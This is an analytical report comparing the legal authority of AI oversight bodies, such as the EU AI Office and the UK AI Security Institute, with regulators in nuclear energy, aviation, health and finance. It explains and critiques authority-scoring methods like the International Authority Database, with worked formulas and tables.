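# Measuring the authority of AI oversight bodies against other regulators

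## What authority means for an oversight body, and which AI bodies are at issue

The public bodies that governments have set up to oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI) differ widely in their legal powers. The European Union's AI Office can demand documents from any company that provides a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can serve many different tasks. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the company "shall supply the information requested". If it fails to, *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (both articles are cited from the European Commission's edition). The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) also examines advanced models, but it has no such right. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that "AISI is not a regulator".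 A minister told Parliament in February 2025 that the institute's work was rooted in partnerships with the companies at the frontier of AI development (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

The contrast is less simple in practice than in law. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Two months earlier, a British minister had told the House of Lords that the UK institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The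 institute therefore saw two of the year's most capable models early without any legal power to require access. If a developer refuses a request, the AI Office can start proceedings for a fine, while the institute can only ask again.

Political scientists have developed ways to score the authority of international organizations from their founding texts. The same methods can help compare AI bodies with those that oversee nuclear energy, aviation, health and finance.

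### Authority, and what it is easily confused with

Authority is the recognized right to make binding decisions or competent judgments that others defer to. This definition follows *The International Authority Database* (Zürn, Tokhi and Binder, 2021), a dataset that covers 34 international organizations up to 2013. Binding decisions set what someone must do, while a competent judgment establishes what is true, such as whether a state has complied with a treaty.

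This definition draws on Max Weber and Joseph Raz. Weber, a German sociologist, distinguished power, the chance of getting one's way against resistance, from legitimate rule, where people obey a command because they accept the right of whoever gives it. Zürn and colleagues take from Weber the idea of voluntary deference, which suits international organizations because states usually join them by choice and they have far fewer resources than their members. Raz, a legal philosopher, observed that authority can mean permission to do something or the right to grant permission to others. An aviation regulator that certifies aircraft has authority in the second sense. Raz also argued that an authoritative instruction replaces reasons a person would otherwise have weighed, so someone who obeys only after deciding independently that the instruction is wise is taking advice rather than deferring to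 authority.

Hooghe and colleagues (2017), in *International Authority*, define political authority more narrowly, as the power to make collective decisions on the basis of "a recognized obligation to obey". Their definition leaves out competent judgments. This matters for AI because most existing AI bodies produce judgments and very few issue orders. A testing institute without legal powers has no authority under this definition, but it could have some under the wider one if companies or governments have accepted its findings as settling the question.

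A hypothetical case shows how authority differs from power, influence and expertise. Suppose a government body tests a new model and finds that it makes cyberattacks easier, and the developer postpones the release. If the developer does so because ministers have hinted that it will otherwise lose public contracts, it is responding to power. If it wants to stay on good terms with the body's staff, it is responding to their influence. If its engineers read the test results and find them convincing, the body's expertise has persuaded them, but they have still made up their own minds. The body has exercised authority only if the developer thinks the model is safe but postpones anyway because it accepts that the body has the right to decide.

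Real cases mix these motives. A fine of 3% of turnover is a threat as well as a legal consequence, and a company may comply purely out of fear. But unlike a bare threat, the fine rests on legislation that gives the Commission the right to impose it, obliges the Commission to hear the company first, and lets the EU's Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase the amount. Expertise can also become authority when addressees agree in advance to act on a body's findings without repeating the work.

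Effectiveness, meaning whether the problem gets smaller, is also separate from authority. Zürn and colleagues suggest using authority to explain how well organizations perform, which is possible only if the measure of authority excludes performance. A body with wide powers may lack the people to use them. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judges the AI Office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate". A testing institute with no powers may still prevent harm by reporting a flaw to a developer willing to fix it.

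Treaties, statutes, charters and rules of procedure grant formal authority. Actual authority is how far addressees defer to a body in practice. Zürn and colleagues measure formal authority because anyone can look up a public legal text and repeat the coding, and because informal practices tend to bind states less than written rules do, especially where interests conflict. The second reason also applies to AI companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". The drawback of a purely formal measure is that it leaves out the UK institute's early access to Mythos and Fable.

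### Autonomy and bindingness

Zürn and colleagues split authority into autonomy and bindingness. Autonomy is how far a body can decide without the consent of each member state or, for a national body, of the government that created it. Bindingness is how far a body's decisions or instruments reduce the freedom to choose of the state or firm they are meant to constrain.

An oversight body's decisions can be more or less binding. Recipients are free to ignore advice. A convention that needs ratification binds only the states that ratify it, while a UN Security Council resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace, binds every member without ratification. Powers to check compliance also vary. A state has less choice over what it reveals to an organization that may inspect sites than to one that only collects the state's own reports.

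A body needs both autonomy and binding decisions to have authority over states in this sense. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has significant autonomy in developing its recommendations, according to Zürn and colleagues, but these do not formally bind any state. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) makes highly binding decisions, but only with the consensus of all its members. Neither therefore exercises authority over states. The scoring multiplies autonomy by bindingness, so strength in one cannot make up for the absence of the other.

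Both verdicts are open to objection. The IPCC has less autonomy than the example implies, because government delegates approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. Its large effect on public debate about the climate counts as influence, but its mandate is entirely non-binding and gives it no right to decide. NATO scored in the lowest quarter of the 34 organizations in 2010. The score measures what NATO can require of a member that disagrees, so a low figure is reasonable even for the world's strongest alliance.

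States can give an organization autonomy through delegation or pooling, which Hooghe and Marks (2014) treat as independent dimensions in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*. Delegation means that states hand tasks to an independent body such as a secretariat. On this account, they do so to make cooperation easier, since it gets harder as an organization takes in more members and subjects. Pooling means that states decide together by a vote that can override a single member, so each state gives up its veto. The European Commission is an example of delegation because no single member government controls it. The Security Council is an example of pooling. In 2004, without needing the consent of other UN members, its fifteen members passed Resolution 1540, which obliged every UN member to legislate against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Pooling can be uneven, however,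 since the Council's five permanent members kept their vetoes.

A national body has no member states, so pooling does not apply, and its autonomy depends on how much freedom its government gives it. For an institute inside a ministry, the question is whether a minister can direct its work or withhold its findings. Every reference to the AI Office in the AI Act means the Commission, under a definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64*. The office therefore cannot legally act separately from the Commission, and it is as independent of the member states as the Commission is.

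### Why the addressee matters

International organizations mostly bind states, while national regulators mostly bind firms. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, adopts standards for its member states, which apply them to airlines through national law. An international rule therefore reaches companies through governments, which can weaken it. A national regulator acts on companies directly, but only where its country's law applies.

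That last condition matters a great deal for AI because firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes these firms as outside the UK's "jurisdictional reach". A British regulator with strong formal powers would have to use them mainly on foreign companies that want to do business in Britain.

Recognition also takes a different form depending on whether a body has authority over states or firms. A state usually recognizes an organization's authority by joining it, and can withdraw. A firm gives no comparable consent to a statute. The legislature recognizes the regulator's right on behalf of everyone under its law, and the firm can exit only by leaving the market. A score for authority over states therefore describes a different relationship from a score for authority over firms, even when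 the two are equal. Any comparison between an AI body and, for example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to state whom each binds. The AI Office involves both kinds of authority. Zürn and colleagues count the EU as an international organization, and it had the highest score in their sample in 2010, but the office's powers over model providers apply directly to companies.

### The AI bodies

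AI safety institutes are government technical bodies that test advanced AI models. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* lists "no regulatory powers" among the features that these two share with Japan's institute. Britain's institute replaced "safety" in its name with "security" in 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

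An international network links the institutes and similar bodies so they can share methods and findings. Ten countries and the EU announced it at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and promotes the development and adoption of AI in Europe. It has more than 125 staff, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. CFG's 2024 comparison, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, found that the Office was the only member of the network with regulatory powers.

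The United Nations General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research on AI's risks and benefits, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and other participants together to discuss policy.

There are also proposals for institutions that do not exist yet, and they have little in common. CFG raises the idea of a "CERN for AI", a research centre modelled on the European particle physics laboratory. Others want an inspectorate like the IAEA. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has called for evidence on a global convention on AI safety and security, which the UK might help to secure during its G20 presidency in 2027. A laboratory need not have authority over anyone, while an inspectorate needs a right of entry to be of much use. A convention binds the states that ratify it, whether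 or not it sets up a body to check on them.

### What a measurement is for

People who design a new body have to decide its powers task by task, and it helps them to know which powers states have agreed to before. In the International Authority Database, which scores authority from 0 to 1, the average is 0.45 for agenda setting (deciding which matters come up for decision), 0.14 for monitoring whether members comply, and 0.17 for enforcement. An AI inspectorate would need powers to monitor and enforce, which states have been far more reluctant to grant than a say over the agenda.

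Measurement also helps in judging a proposal. Calling a proposed body "an IAEA for AI" gives it some of the standing of an agency with inspectors and decades of practice, whatever powers the draft text contains. Coding the draft and the IAEA's statute by the same rules shows how much of the IAEA model the drafters have copied.

The third use is to test the claim that AI is under-regulated. Three British institutions made versions of this claim in the second half of 2026. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, found a gap between identifying AI risks and preventing them, as reported in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the legal landscape "patchy and confused", with no single body to co-ordinate regulation. In November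 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and to halt their deployment.

Each of these claims implies that current arrangements fall short of some standard. A comparison with nuclear energy or aviation makes that standard checkable, but cannot alone settle whether the claims are right. The Joint Committee on Human Rights itself notes that many existing laws may already apply to AI systems, so other bodies could regulate AI a fair amount even if a dedicated AI body has little authority. Having fewer powers than an aviation authority is also not a defect in itself, and anyone who calls it one still has to explain what the missing powers would prevent.

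## How the International Authority Database turns legal texts into a score

To score an organization, coders for the International Authority Database read its legal texts, identify which body performs each policy function, and record how that body makes decisions and how far those decisions bind member states. A formula turns these records into a score for each function and one for the whole organization. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, so anyone who codes a charter by the same rules can score an organization that the database does not cover.

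### The organizations and their documents

Zürn and colleagues started from a list of 174 international organizations. Each had to be intergovernmental and independent, have at least three member states, and be active in 2012. The independence rule excludes any organization created by another, because the parent organization determines its powers. This rule would also exclude the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up. The 2012 rule leaves out organizations that collapsed earlier, so the database's historical averages cover only those that survived until then.

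The researchers sorted the list by subject (economy, human rights and culture, security, or several issues at once) and by region (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe or the world). They then sampled a fifth of the organizations across the resulting 20 groups. This technique, stratified random sampling, keeps the mix of subjects and regions in the sample close to the mix in the full list. The sample contains 34 organizations, of which 14 are global and 19 deal with economic matters.

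In some groups the researchers deliberately chose well-known organizations instead of selecting at random. They preferred the EU to, for example, the Council of the Baltic Sea States. They report that a check found no bias by region, subject or prominence. A rough calculation also suggests that choosing the EU had little effect on the average. Replacing it with an organization that scored zero would have lowered the 2010 mean only from 0.27 to 0.25.

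The sample includes the World Health Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. It does not include the International Atomic Energy Agency or the International Civil Aviation Organization. Researchers can therefore compare AI bodies with some published scores in health and finance, but they would have to code the legal texts of the nuclear and aviation bodies themselves.

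The coders used a questionnaire of more than 100 items and worked through more than 1,000 legal documents. They coded several hundred bodies, such as councils, courts and secretariats, within the 34 organizations for every year from each organization's creation to 2013.

### Seven policy functions

The database covers what organizations do to their member states and leaves out most of their internal business, such as dividing up the budget. It scores seven functions, including two not yet mentioned in this report. Norm interpretation means settling disputes about facts and about what the rules mean. Evaluation means reviewing whether the organization's own procedures serve its aims.

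| Function | Autonomy is higher when | Bindingness is higher when |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | the secretariat and outside parties, as well as states, propose and negotiate items | a single state finds it harder to change the agenda |
| Rule making | individual states have less control over the decision | rules bind states directly, without ratification |
| Monitoring | dedicated international bodies do the checking | the organization has more intrusive ways to get information, such as on-site inspections |
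| Norm interpretation | courts or other outsiders can start and decide cases | judgments bind and are hard to appeal |
| Enforcement | international bodies impose sanctions outside member states' control | the available sanctions are more severe |
| Knowledge generation | the organization relies less on states for information and develops its own methods | findings become standing agenda items and circulate widely |
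| Evaluation | the organization, rather than its member states, appoints the evaluators | recommendations for internal change reach the organization's agenda |

Bindingness covers quite different things in these rows. Suppose a secretariat can add an item to the agenda on its own, and removing it takes a two-thirds majority. A government that dislikes the item has to sit through the discussion but can still oppose any resulting rule. This is a much smaller burden than economic sanctions. Equally high scores for agenda setting and enforcement therefore represent very unequal burdens, although both count the same in the total.

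Bindingness has its loosest meaning in knowledge generation. Zürn and colleagues reason that widely circulated findings bind states more because they affect public debate. This is hard to reconcile with their judgment that the IPCC has no authority over states. The IPCC is not in the sample, but its widely read reports would presumably earn it some bindingness on this function. The same lenient scoring would help AI bodies that mainly publish assessments.

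### Scoring autonomy

Coders first check whether the legal texts contain a procedure for the function. If there is none, they score autonomy as zero. Otherwise, they record what kind of body makes the decision and what vote it needs.

An assembly includes every member state. A governing body, such as an executive board, includes only some of them. Independent bodies, such as secretariats, standing courts and parliaments, do not consist of member governments. The vote can require unanimity, a simple majority, or a qualified majority, meaning a threshold such as two-thirds. Crossing the three kinds of body with the three voting rules gives nine ranks:

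| Vote needed | Assembly | Governing body | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unanimity** | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| **Qualified majority** | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| **Simple majority** | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The less control each state has over the decision, the higher the rank. The summit of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has rank 1 because it is an assembly that decides unanimously, so every member can block a decision. The IMF's Executive Board has rank 5 because it adopts most policies by qualified majority, so a subset of states decides for all the others and no single state has to agree.

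Secretariats often help prepare decisions that states then adopt. Coders record that an independent organ is involved if the secretariat does more than administrative work, for example by assessing policies or making its own proposals.

The order of the ranks is debatable in places. An assembly that votes by simple majority (rank 3) sits below a governing body that needs unanimity (rank 4), even though any state on the governing body can block its decisions and no state can block the assembly's. This order makes sense for states without a seat on the governing body, since they have no vote there, but it is the wrong way round for states with a seat. A secretariat or court that votes unanimously also ranks as less autonomous than one that votes by simple majority, although unanimity among judges gives no government a veto.

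The nine cells also have no place for a body in which only some members have a veto. The UN Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen, so it is a governing body with a qualified majority. But for its five permanent members, it works like a body that requires unanimity. Rank 5 describes its autonomy from most UN members, while rank 4 is closer to its autonomy from China or the United States.

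### Scoring bindingness

For rule making, coders give each type of instrument one of three values:

- 0 if it does not bind states, as with advice or a recommendation
- 1 if it binds them conditionally, for example only after they ratify it
- 2 if it binds them directly, as Security Council resolutions under Chapter VII do

Coders use the same three levels for norm interpretation. For the other five functions, they record which instruments the organization may use. Monitoring instruments range from collecting states' own reports, through routine checks, to unannounced inspections. Enforcement instruments include calls for corrective action, suspension of membership, economic sanctions and, for the African Union, military action.

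All these values describe what the texts permit. A convention that needs ratification gets a 1 whether every member has ratified it or none has. A sanction likewise counts even if an organization has never used it.

### Combining the two

Autonomy and bindingness are on different scales, so both first have to be converted to run from 0 to 1. The score for a function is then their geometric mean, the square root of one multiplied by the other:

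authority = √(autonomy × bindingness)

For example, a governing body that adopts rules by qualified majority ranks 5 out of 9, so its autonomy is 5/9, or about 0.56. If its rules bind directly, bindingness is 1 and the score is √(0.56 × 1), or about 0.75. If states must ratify the rules, bindingness is 0.5 and the score is about 0.53. If the rules are only advice, bindingness and the score are both 0.

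An ordinary average would give the body that issues only advice a score of 0.28 for its autonomy alone. Zürn and colleagues rule this out because they consider both dimensions necessary for authority. They accept that this makes their measure more conservative, but it also distinguishes authority from mere independence. The square root keeps the result on the same scale as the two dimension scores, so a body with 0.5 on both gets 0.5, where simple multiplication would give 0.25.

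The square root also makes the scores unevenly spaced, even though the codes 0, 1 and 2 are evenly spaced. In the example, moving from advice to rules that bind only after ratification adds 0.53, while moving from those to directly binding rules adds only 0.22. A draft AI convention would therefore get most of the available points for rule making as soon as its text provided for ratification, even if no major AI power ever ratified it.

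Many organizations have several bodies or instruments for the same function. The database keeps the highest score because it is meant to measure the most authority that states have been willing to grant. According to Zürn and colleagues, for example, the assembly of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopts conventions and its Executive Committee adopts supplementary agreements, both by qualified majority. Both instruments need ratification. The formula gives conventions 0.33 and supplementary agreements 0.53, so the FAO's rule making would get 0.53. These figures are illustrative calculations from the published codes and leave out any adjustment for the secretariat's involvement.

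The highest score has to come from a single body using a single instrument. Suppose an organization's secretariat issues guidance on its own authority by simple majority, while its assembly adopts directly binding rules by unanimity. The guidance scores 0 because it binds nobody, and the assembly's rules score 0.33. Combining the secretariat's autonomy with the binding force of the assembly's rules would give the maximum score of 1 for a power that neither body has.

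Keeping only the maximum ignores how broadly a power applies. An organization with one strong power for emergencies gets the same score as one that can use an equally strong power every week. This is a serious limitation for AI bodies, whose powers often cover only models above some size or risk threshold.

Finally, the researchers add up the seven function scores and rescale the total to run from 0 to 1, which amounts to dividing by seven. The published averages are roughly consistent with this, since the seven function means add up to 1.74, a seventh of which is 0.25, and the reported overall mean for all years is 0.24. The researchers weight the functions equally because they consider that all seven contribute equally to authority. They invite others to choose different weights or to combine only some functions, such as monitoring and enforcement. For a proposed AI inspectorate, those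 two would be more informative than the total.

### An uncertainty about unanimity

Zürn and colleagues do not make clear how they convert rank 1, the rank of an assembly in which every state has a veto, into an autonomy value. In one footnote, they write that an organization that depends fully on its members' consensus has no autonomy, and therefore no authority, however binding its decisions are. In the next footnote, they give such an assembly an autonomy value of 1 and reserve 0 for functions that the legal texts do not mention.

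The first footnote suggests subtracting one from the rank and dividing by eight, so that rank 1 becomes 0. The second suggests dividing the rank by nine, so that rank 1 becomes 0.11 and only a missing function gets 0. All the worked scores in this section assume division by nine, because this preserves the difference between a function fully controlled by states and one that does not exist. The table compares the rule-making scores under both conversions.

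| Rank | Direct, rank ÷ 9 | Ratification, rank ÷ 9 | Direct, (rank − 1) ÷ 8 | Ratification, (rank − 1) ÷ 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |

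The choice mainly affects assemblies and hardly changes the scores of independent bodies. An assembly that decides by unanimity and makes directly binding rules scores either 0.33, slightly above the average for rule making, or 0, depending on the choice. Any comparison that includes such a body should give both figures.

The published results do not show which conversion the researchers used. The highest rule-making score in the database is 0.94, which an independent body with a qualified majority and directly binding rules would get under either conversion. If the researchers divided by nine, any organization whose assembly can adopt even one binding rule by unanimity would have a total above zero, so finding one with a total of zero would rule that conversion out. But the researchers attribute the zero totals in the database to a lack of autonomy, bindingness or both, without saying which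 applies to each organization.

### The published scores

In 2010 the average score was 0.27 and the median was 0.25. The EU came first with 0.70, followed by the UN with 0.62, the Andean Community (a group of South American states) with 0.55, and the IMF with 0.54. The Arab Maghreb Union and the Commonwealth Secretariat scored zero. In a ranking of 33 of the organizations, the WHO came tenth and the Bank for International Settlements twenty-sixth.

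Even the EU scores well below the maximum, with a total equivalent to full marks on about five of the seven functions and zero on the other two. An AI body with a total of 0.3 would be slightly above average for an international organization, though it might look weak beside a national regulator.

NATO's position is uncertain because Zürn and colleagues contradict themselves. In their text, they place it in the lowest quarter for 2010, together with two other security organizations. But they rank it nineteenth of 33 organizations, ahead of the OECD and ASEAN, and the lowest quarter would start at about twenty-sixth. NATO is therefore a poor example to base an argument on.

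The averages for each function cover all years in the database, so they are not directly comparable with the totals for 2010:

| Function | Mean | Standard deviation | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Norm interpretation | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Rule making | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Knowledge generation | 0.27 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Enforcement | 0.17 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
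| Monitoring | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Evaluation | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

Some of these averages need to be read alongside the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the mean. Knowledge generation has a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.43. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest standard deviation possible with that mean is 0.44, which occurs only if every score is either 0 or 1. Most organizations must therefore have had almost no authority to generate knowledge, while roughly a quarter scored close to 1. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization, for example, scored 1 in 2010. Zürn and colleagues interpret the 0.27 as a medium level, which suggests to them that states are only partly willing to hand over this task. But hardly any organization scores near the average, so 0.27 would be a misleading benchmark for an AI body.

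Monitoring scores, by contrast, have a standard deviation of only 0.17. Most organizations have little or no authority to monitor, and high scores are rare, so the low average fairly describes what states usually accept. The researchers were somewhat surprised that this average is even lower than the one for enforcement.

Organizations with similar tasks can have different profiles. The Andean Community and the Central African Economic and Monetary Community both promote regional economic cooperation, and both score highest on knowledge generation. Both also score high on rule making and, because they have standing courts that can bind their members, on norm interpretation. But the Central African organization has no authority to monitor or enforce, while the Andean Community has a fair amount of both. A total score would show that the Andean Community has more authority, but not that the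 difference lies in monitoring and enforcement.

The UN and the African Union resemble each other more. In both, the secretariat helps shape the agenda. Both can also adopt rules that bind members directly, the UN through the Security Council and the African Union through regulations of its Executive Council. Both score high on enforcement, which fits their mandates to keep the peace. The UN's scores are generally higher, but the functions rank in a similar order in both.

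Authority has grown over the decades, most in agenda setting, norm interpretation and rule making, and little in monitoring and enforcement. Zürn and colleagues link the growth in rule making to more majority voting in governing bodies and to decisions that are more binding. Over the whole period, scores vary about three times as much between organizations (0.17) as within organizations over time (0.057). Organizations that start with little authority have therefore tended not to catch up, though there may be exceptions. This is a reason to take the first charter of an AI body seriously.

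### Later versions of the data

The published scores end in 2013, ten years before the first AI safety institutes, so any treaty that states have amended since 2013 needs coding again. Tokhi and Binder describe a later version, with 36 organizations and data up to 2015, in *Explaining Change*, an undated abstract. They use it to study why some organizations have gained authority and others have lost it, but they do not mention a public release. The scores given here come from the 2021 article. The other main dataset, *International Authority*, covers 76 organizations up to 2019 and ranks several of the same organizations very differently.

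## Other measures, and why they rank the same organization differently

In 2010 the World Health Organization (WHO) ranked tenth of 33 organizations in the International Authority Database. The other main dataset, the Measure of International Authority, ranked it second on pooling and twenty-second on delegation. Both teams of coders worked from written rules, but they looked at different decisions and combined the results differently.

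### The Measure of International Authority

Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and their colleagues built this dataset. Unlike the International Authority Database, it includes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) among its 76 organizations. The current release, *International Authority*, has scores from 1950 to 2019. It replaces a version in which a coding error affected some delegation scores, so figures from that earlier version need checking.

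The dataset scores delegation and pooling separately, with no single authority score, because an organization can have much of one and little of the other. Across organizations in 2010, the correlation between them was only 0.14. *From Scoring to Aggregation* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two organizations. The International Maritime Organization is in the top tenth on pooling because governments adopt its rules by simple majority, but its staff mostly provide secretarial support. The Economic Community of West African States is in the top tenth on delegation. Only its secretariat can propose policy, except on peacekeeping, and private individuals can bring cases to its court. But its members have kept their vetoes almost everywhere, so it is in the bottom third on pooling.

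Coders look at six areas of decision:

- admitting members
- suspending members
- changing the organization's constitution
- setting the budget
- dealing with members that do not pay
- making policy

For each area, Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017) record who can put a proposal forward, who makes the final decision and how the organization settles disputes. *How We Apply the Coding Scheme* lists 34 items, which produce between 57 and 134 observations a year for each organization. The researchers also flag four kinds of doubt: limited information, cases that fall between two categories, disagreement among coders or experts, and contradictory sources. Anyone coding AI bodies could usefully flag the same doubts, since many of these bodies' founding texts are short and untested.

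Only one of the six areas, policy making, concerns the problem an organization exists to solve. None of them covers inspecting sites or producing knowledge. The IAEA has one of the highest pooling scores, partly because two-thirds of its Board of Governors and General Conference can suspend a member. Its right to inspect nuclear sites does not add to that score.

### How one score is computed

Suppose an invented treaty organization adopts conventions by a two-thirds vote of its assembly. The conventions are conditionally binding, and only on states that ratify them. Coders would calculate its pooling score for policy making as follows:

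1. They score the final vote. A decision by a single state gets 0, unanimity 0.33, a qualified majority 0.66 and a simple majority 1, so the assembly gets 0.66.
2. They multiply by a weight for how far the result binds states. Here the weight is 0.375, which gives 0.25.
3. They score the right to propose. If any single state can propose a convention (0), and so can a board of states by simple majority (1), the average is 0.5. The same weight reduces it to 0.19.
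4. They average the results of steps 2 and 3, which gives 0.22.

The organization's pooling score is the average over all six areas. The weights for policy making are:

| Ratification rule | Binding | Conditionally binding | Not binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Some states ratify, all are bound | 0.75 | 0.563 | 0.188 |
| Only states that ratify are bound | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
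| All states must ratify | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.063 |

The weights are generous for advice. A recommendation that nobody has to follow gets 0.25, as much as a binding convention that every member must ratify. If an AI forum issued only advice but adopted it by simple majority, its final decisions on policy would score 0.25 under these weights, while its rule making would score 0 in the International Authority Database.

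For delegation, coders instead score each body's independence from governments, from 0 for a body of government representatives to 1 for an independent secretariat. If the secretariat, the board and individual states can all propose conventions in the invented organization, agenda setting averages 0.33. The final decision scores 0 because only states vote on it.

The third component is based on seven questions about dispute settlement. A standing tribunal with compulsory jurisdiction, automatic access and binding rulings would get four points out of seven, or 0.57, even if only states could sue and the other two answers scored 0. The three components would then average 0.30, compared with 0.11 without the tribunal. A court can therefore nearly triple an organization's delegation score even when states still decide its policies.

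### Brown's delegation metric

Brown (2010), in *Measuring Delegation*, proposed a metric that includes inspections, enforcement and resources. It has eight indicators of authority and autonomy and two of resources, and the total is simply their sum. Brown applied it to the IAEA and the International Monetary Fund (IMF):

| Indicator | Range | IAEA 1958 | IAEA 1998 | IMF 1948 | IMF 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
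| Bargaining (proposing or making rules) | 0–4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Monitoring | 0–7 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Judging compliance | 0–3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Enforcement | 0–5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Staff selection | 0–3 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Financial autonomy | 0–6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Management autonomy | 0–2 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Obligations of member states | 0–7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Size of budget | 0–5 | 0.14 | 1.67 | 0.02 | 4.83 |
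| Size of staff | 0–3 | 0.39 | 2.13 | 0.40 | 2.69 |
| **Total** | | **16.85** | **28.65** | **11.36** | **27.46** |

The article has some inconsistencies. Brown gives the full range as 0 to 48, but the listed maximums add up to 45. The article's text also puts the IAEA's 1958 total at 15.82 and the IMF's monitoring at 1 rather than 2. The columns of the published tables add up, so their totals are safer to use.

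Brown's formula gives the IAEA in 1998 and the IMF in 2005 similar totals for different reasons. On the first four indicators, which cover powers, the IAEA has 13 out of 19 points and the IMF has 7. The IMF nearly catches up because it gets 7.5 points for its budget and staff, while the IAEA gets 3.8. Because the formula adds the indicators, resources can make up for missing powers. The International Authority Database prevents this by excluding resources and multiplying autonomy by bindingness. A well-funded AI institute without legal powers would gain from Brown's formula in the same way as the IMF.

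Brown also drew on interviews and on how the organizations worked in practice. The IAEA scores 3 for bargaining, for example, because of its role in shaping policy, which Brown calls largely informal. The metric therefore mixes formal and actual authority, and a coder working only from the legal texts might not reach the same figure.

The monitoring indicator is still useful because it breaks inspection into separate rights. A body gets one point each for choosing the time, place and intrusiveness of routine checks, and another for analysing the data. Special investigations earn one point if only a member state can trigger them, two if the body itself can, and three if an outsider can. These distinctions would help in assessing a proposed AI inspectorate, because a right to inspect could range from visits by appointment to surprise searches.

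### Indices for domestic regulators

Political scientists have also scored national regulators, mostly to measure how well the law protects those regulators from politicians. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, describe an index that Gilardi developed from earlier work on central banks. It mainly measures independence, based on the terms on which the regulator's leaders serve, its relationship with elected politicians, and its control over its money and organization. But it also includes the regulator's powers to make rules, monitor and impose sanctions.

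Its scores run from 0 to 0.83 across 16 European countries and seven sectors, with a median of 0.46. Regulators of energy, telecommunications and finance are fairly consistently more independent than those of food safety and the environment, so an AI regulator with an average score would look less independent than a financial regulator but more independent than many environmental ones.

Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, object to including a regulator's powers in an index of its independence. A regulator may have few powers and use them freely, or many powers that a minister controls. If regulators with high scores on an index that combines the two get better results, a researcher cannot tell whether independence or power made the difference. This objection also applies to total scores in the International Authority Database, though not to its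 separate records of autonomy and bindingness. Anyone who uses the database's method for AI bodies should therefore publish the autonomy and bindingness scores next to their product.

Hanretty and Koop also object to what coders do when the law is silent. Gilardi treats a statute that does not mention dismissal as permitting it, while a well-known central bank index treats the same silence as a ban. Hanretty and Koop point out that legislators may leave out a safeguard because they take it for granted. Silence is a bigger problem when scoring a testing institute inside a ministry, which may have no detailed statute.

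To avoid choosing weights by judgment, Hanretty and Koop used item response theory, a statistical method common in educational testing. It treats each legal safeguard like an exam question and estimates how much independence a regulator needs to "pass" it. They surveyed 502 regulators around the world and obtained data on 175. Four items turned out to be poor indicators of independence:

- reporting duties to the legislature
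- the method of appointing board members
- the method of appointing the chief executive
- whether the regulator has sole responsibility for its sector

Hanretty and Koop dropped all four, so their index measures only independence. The data come from the regulators' own answers, but these closely matched the statutes of the 20 competition authorities that Hanretty and Koop checked.

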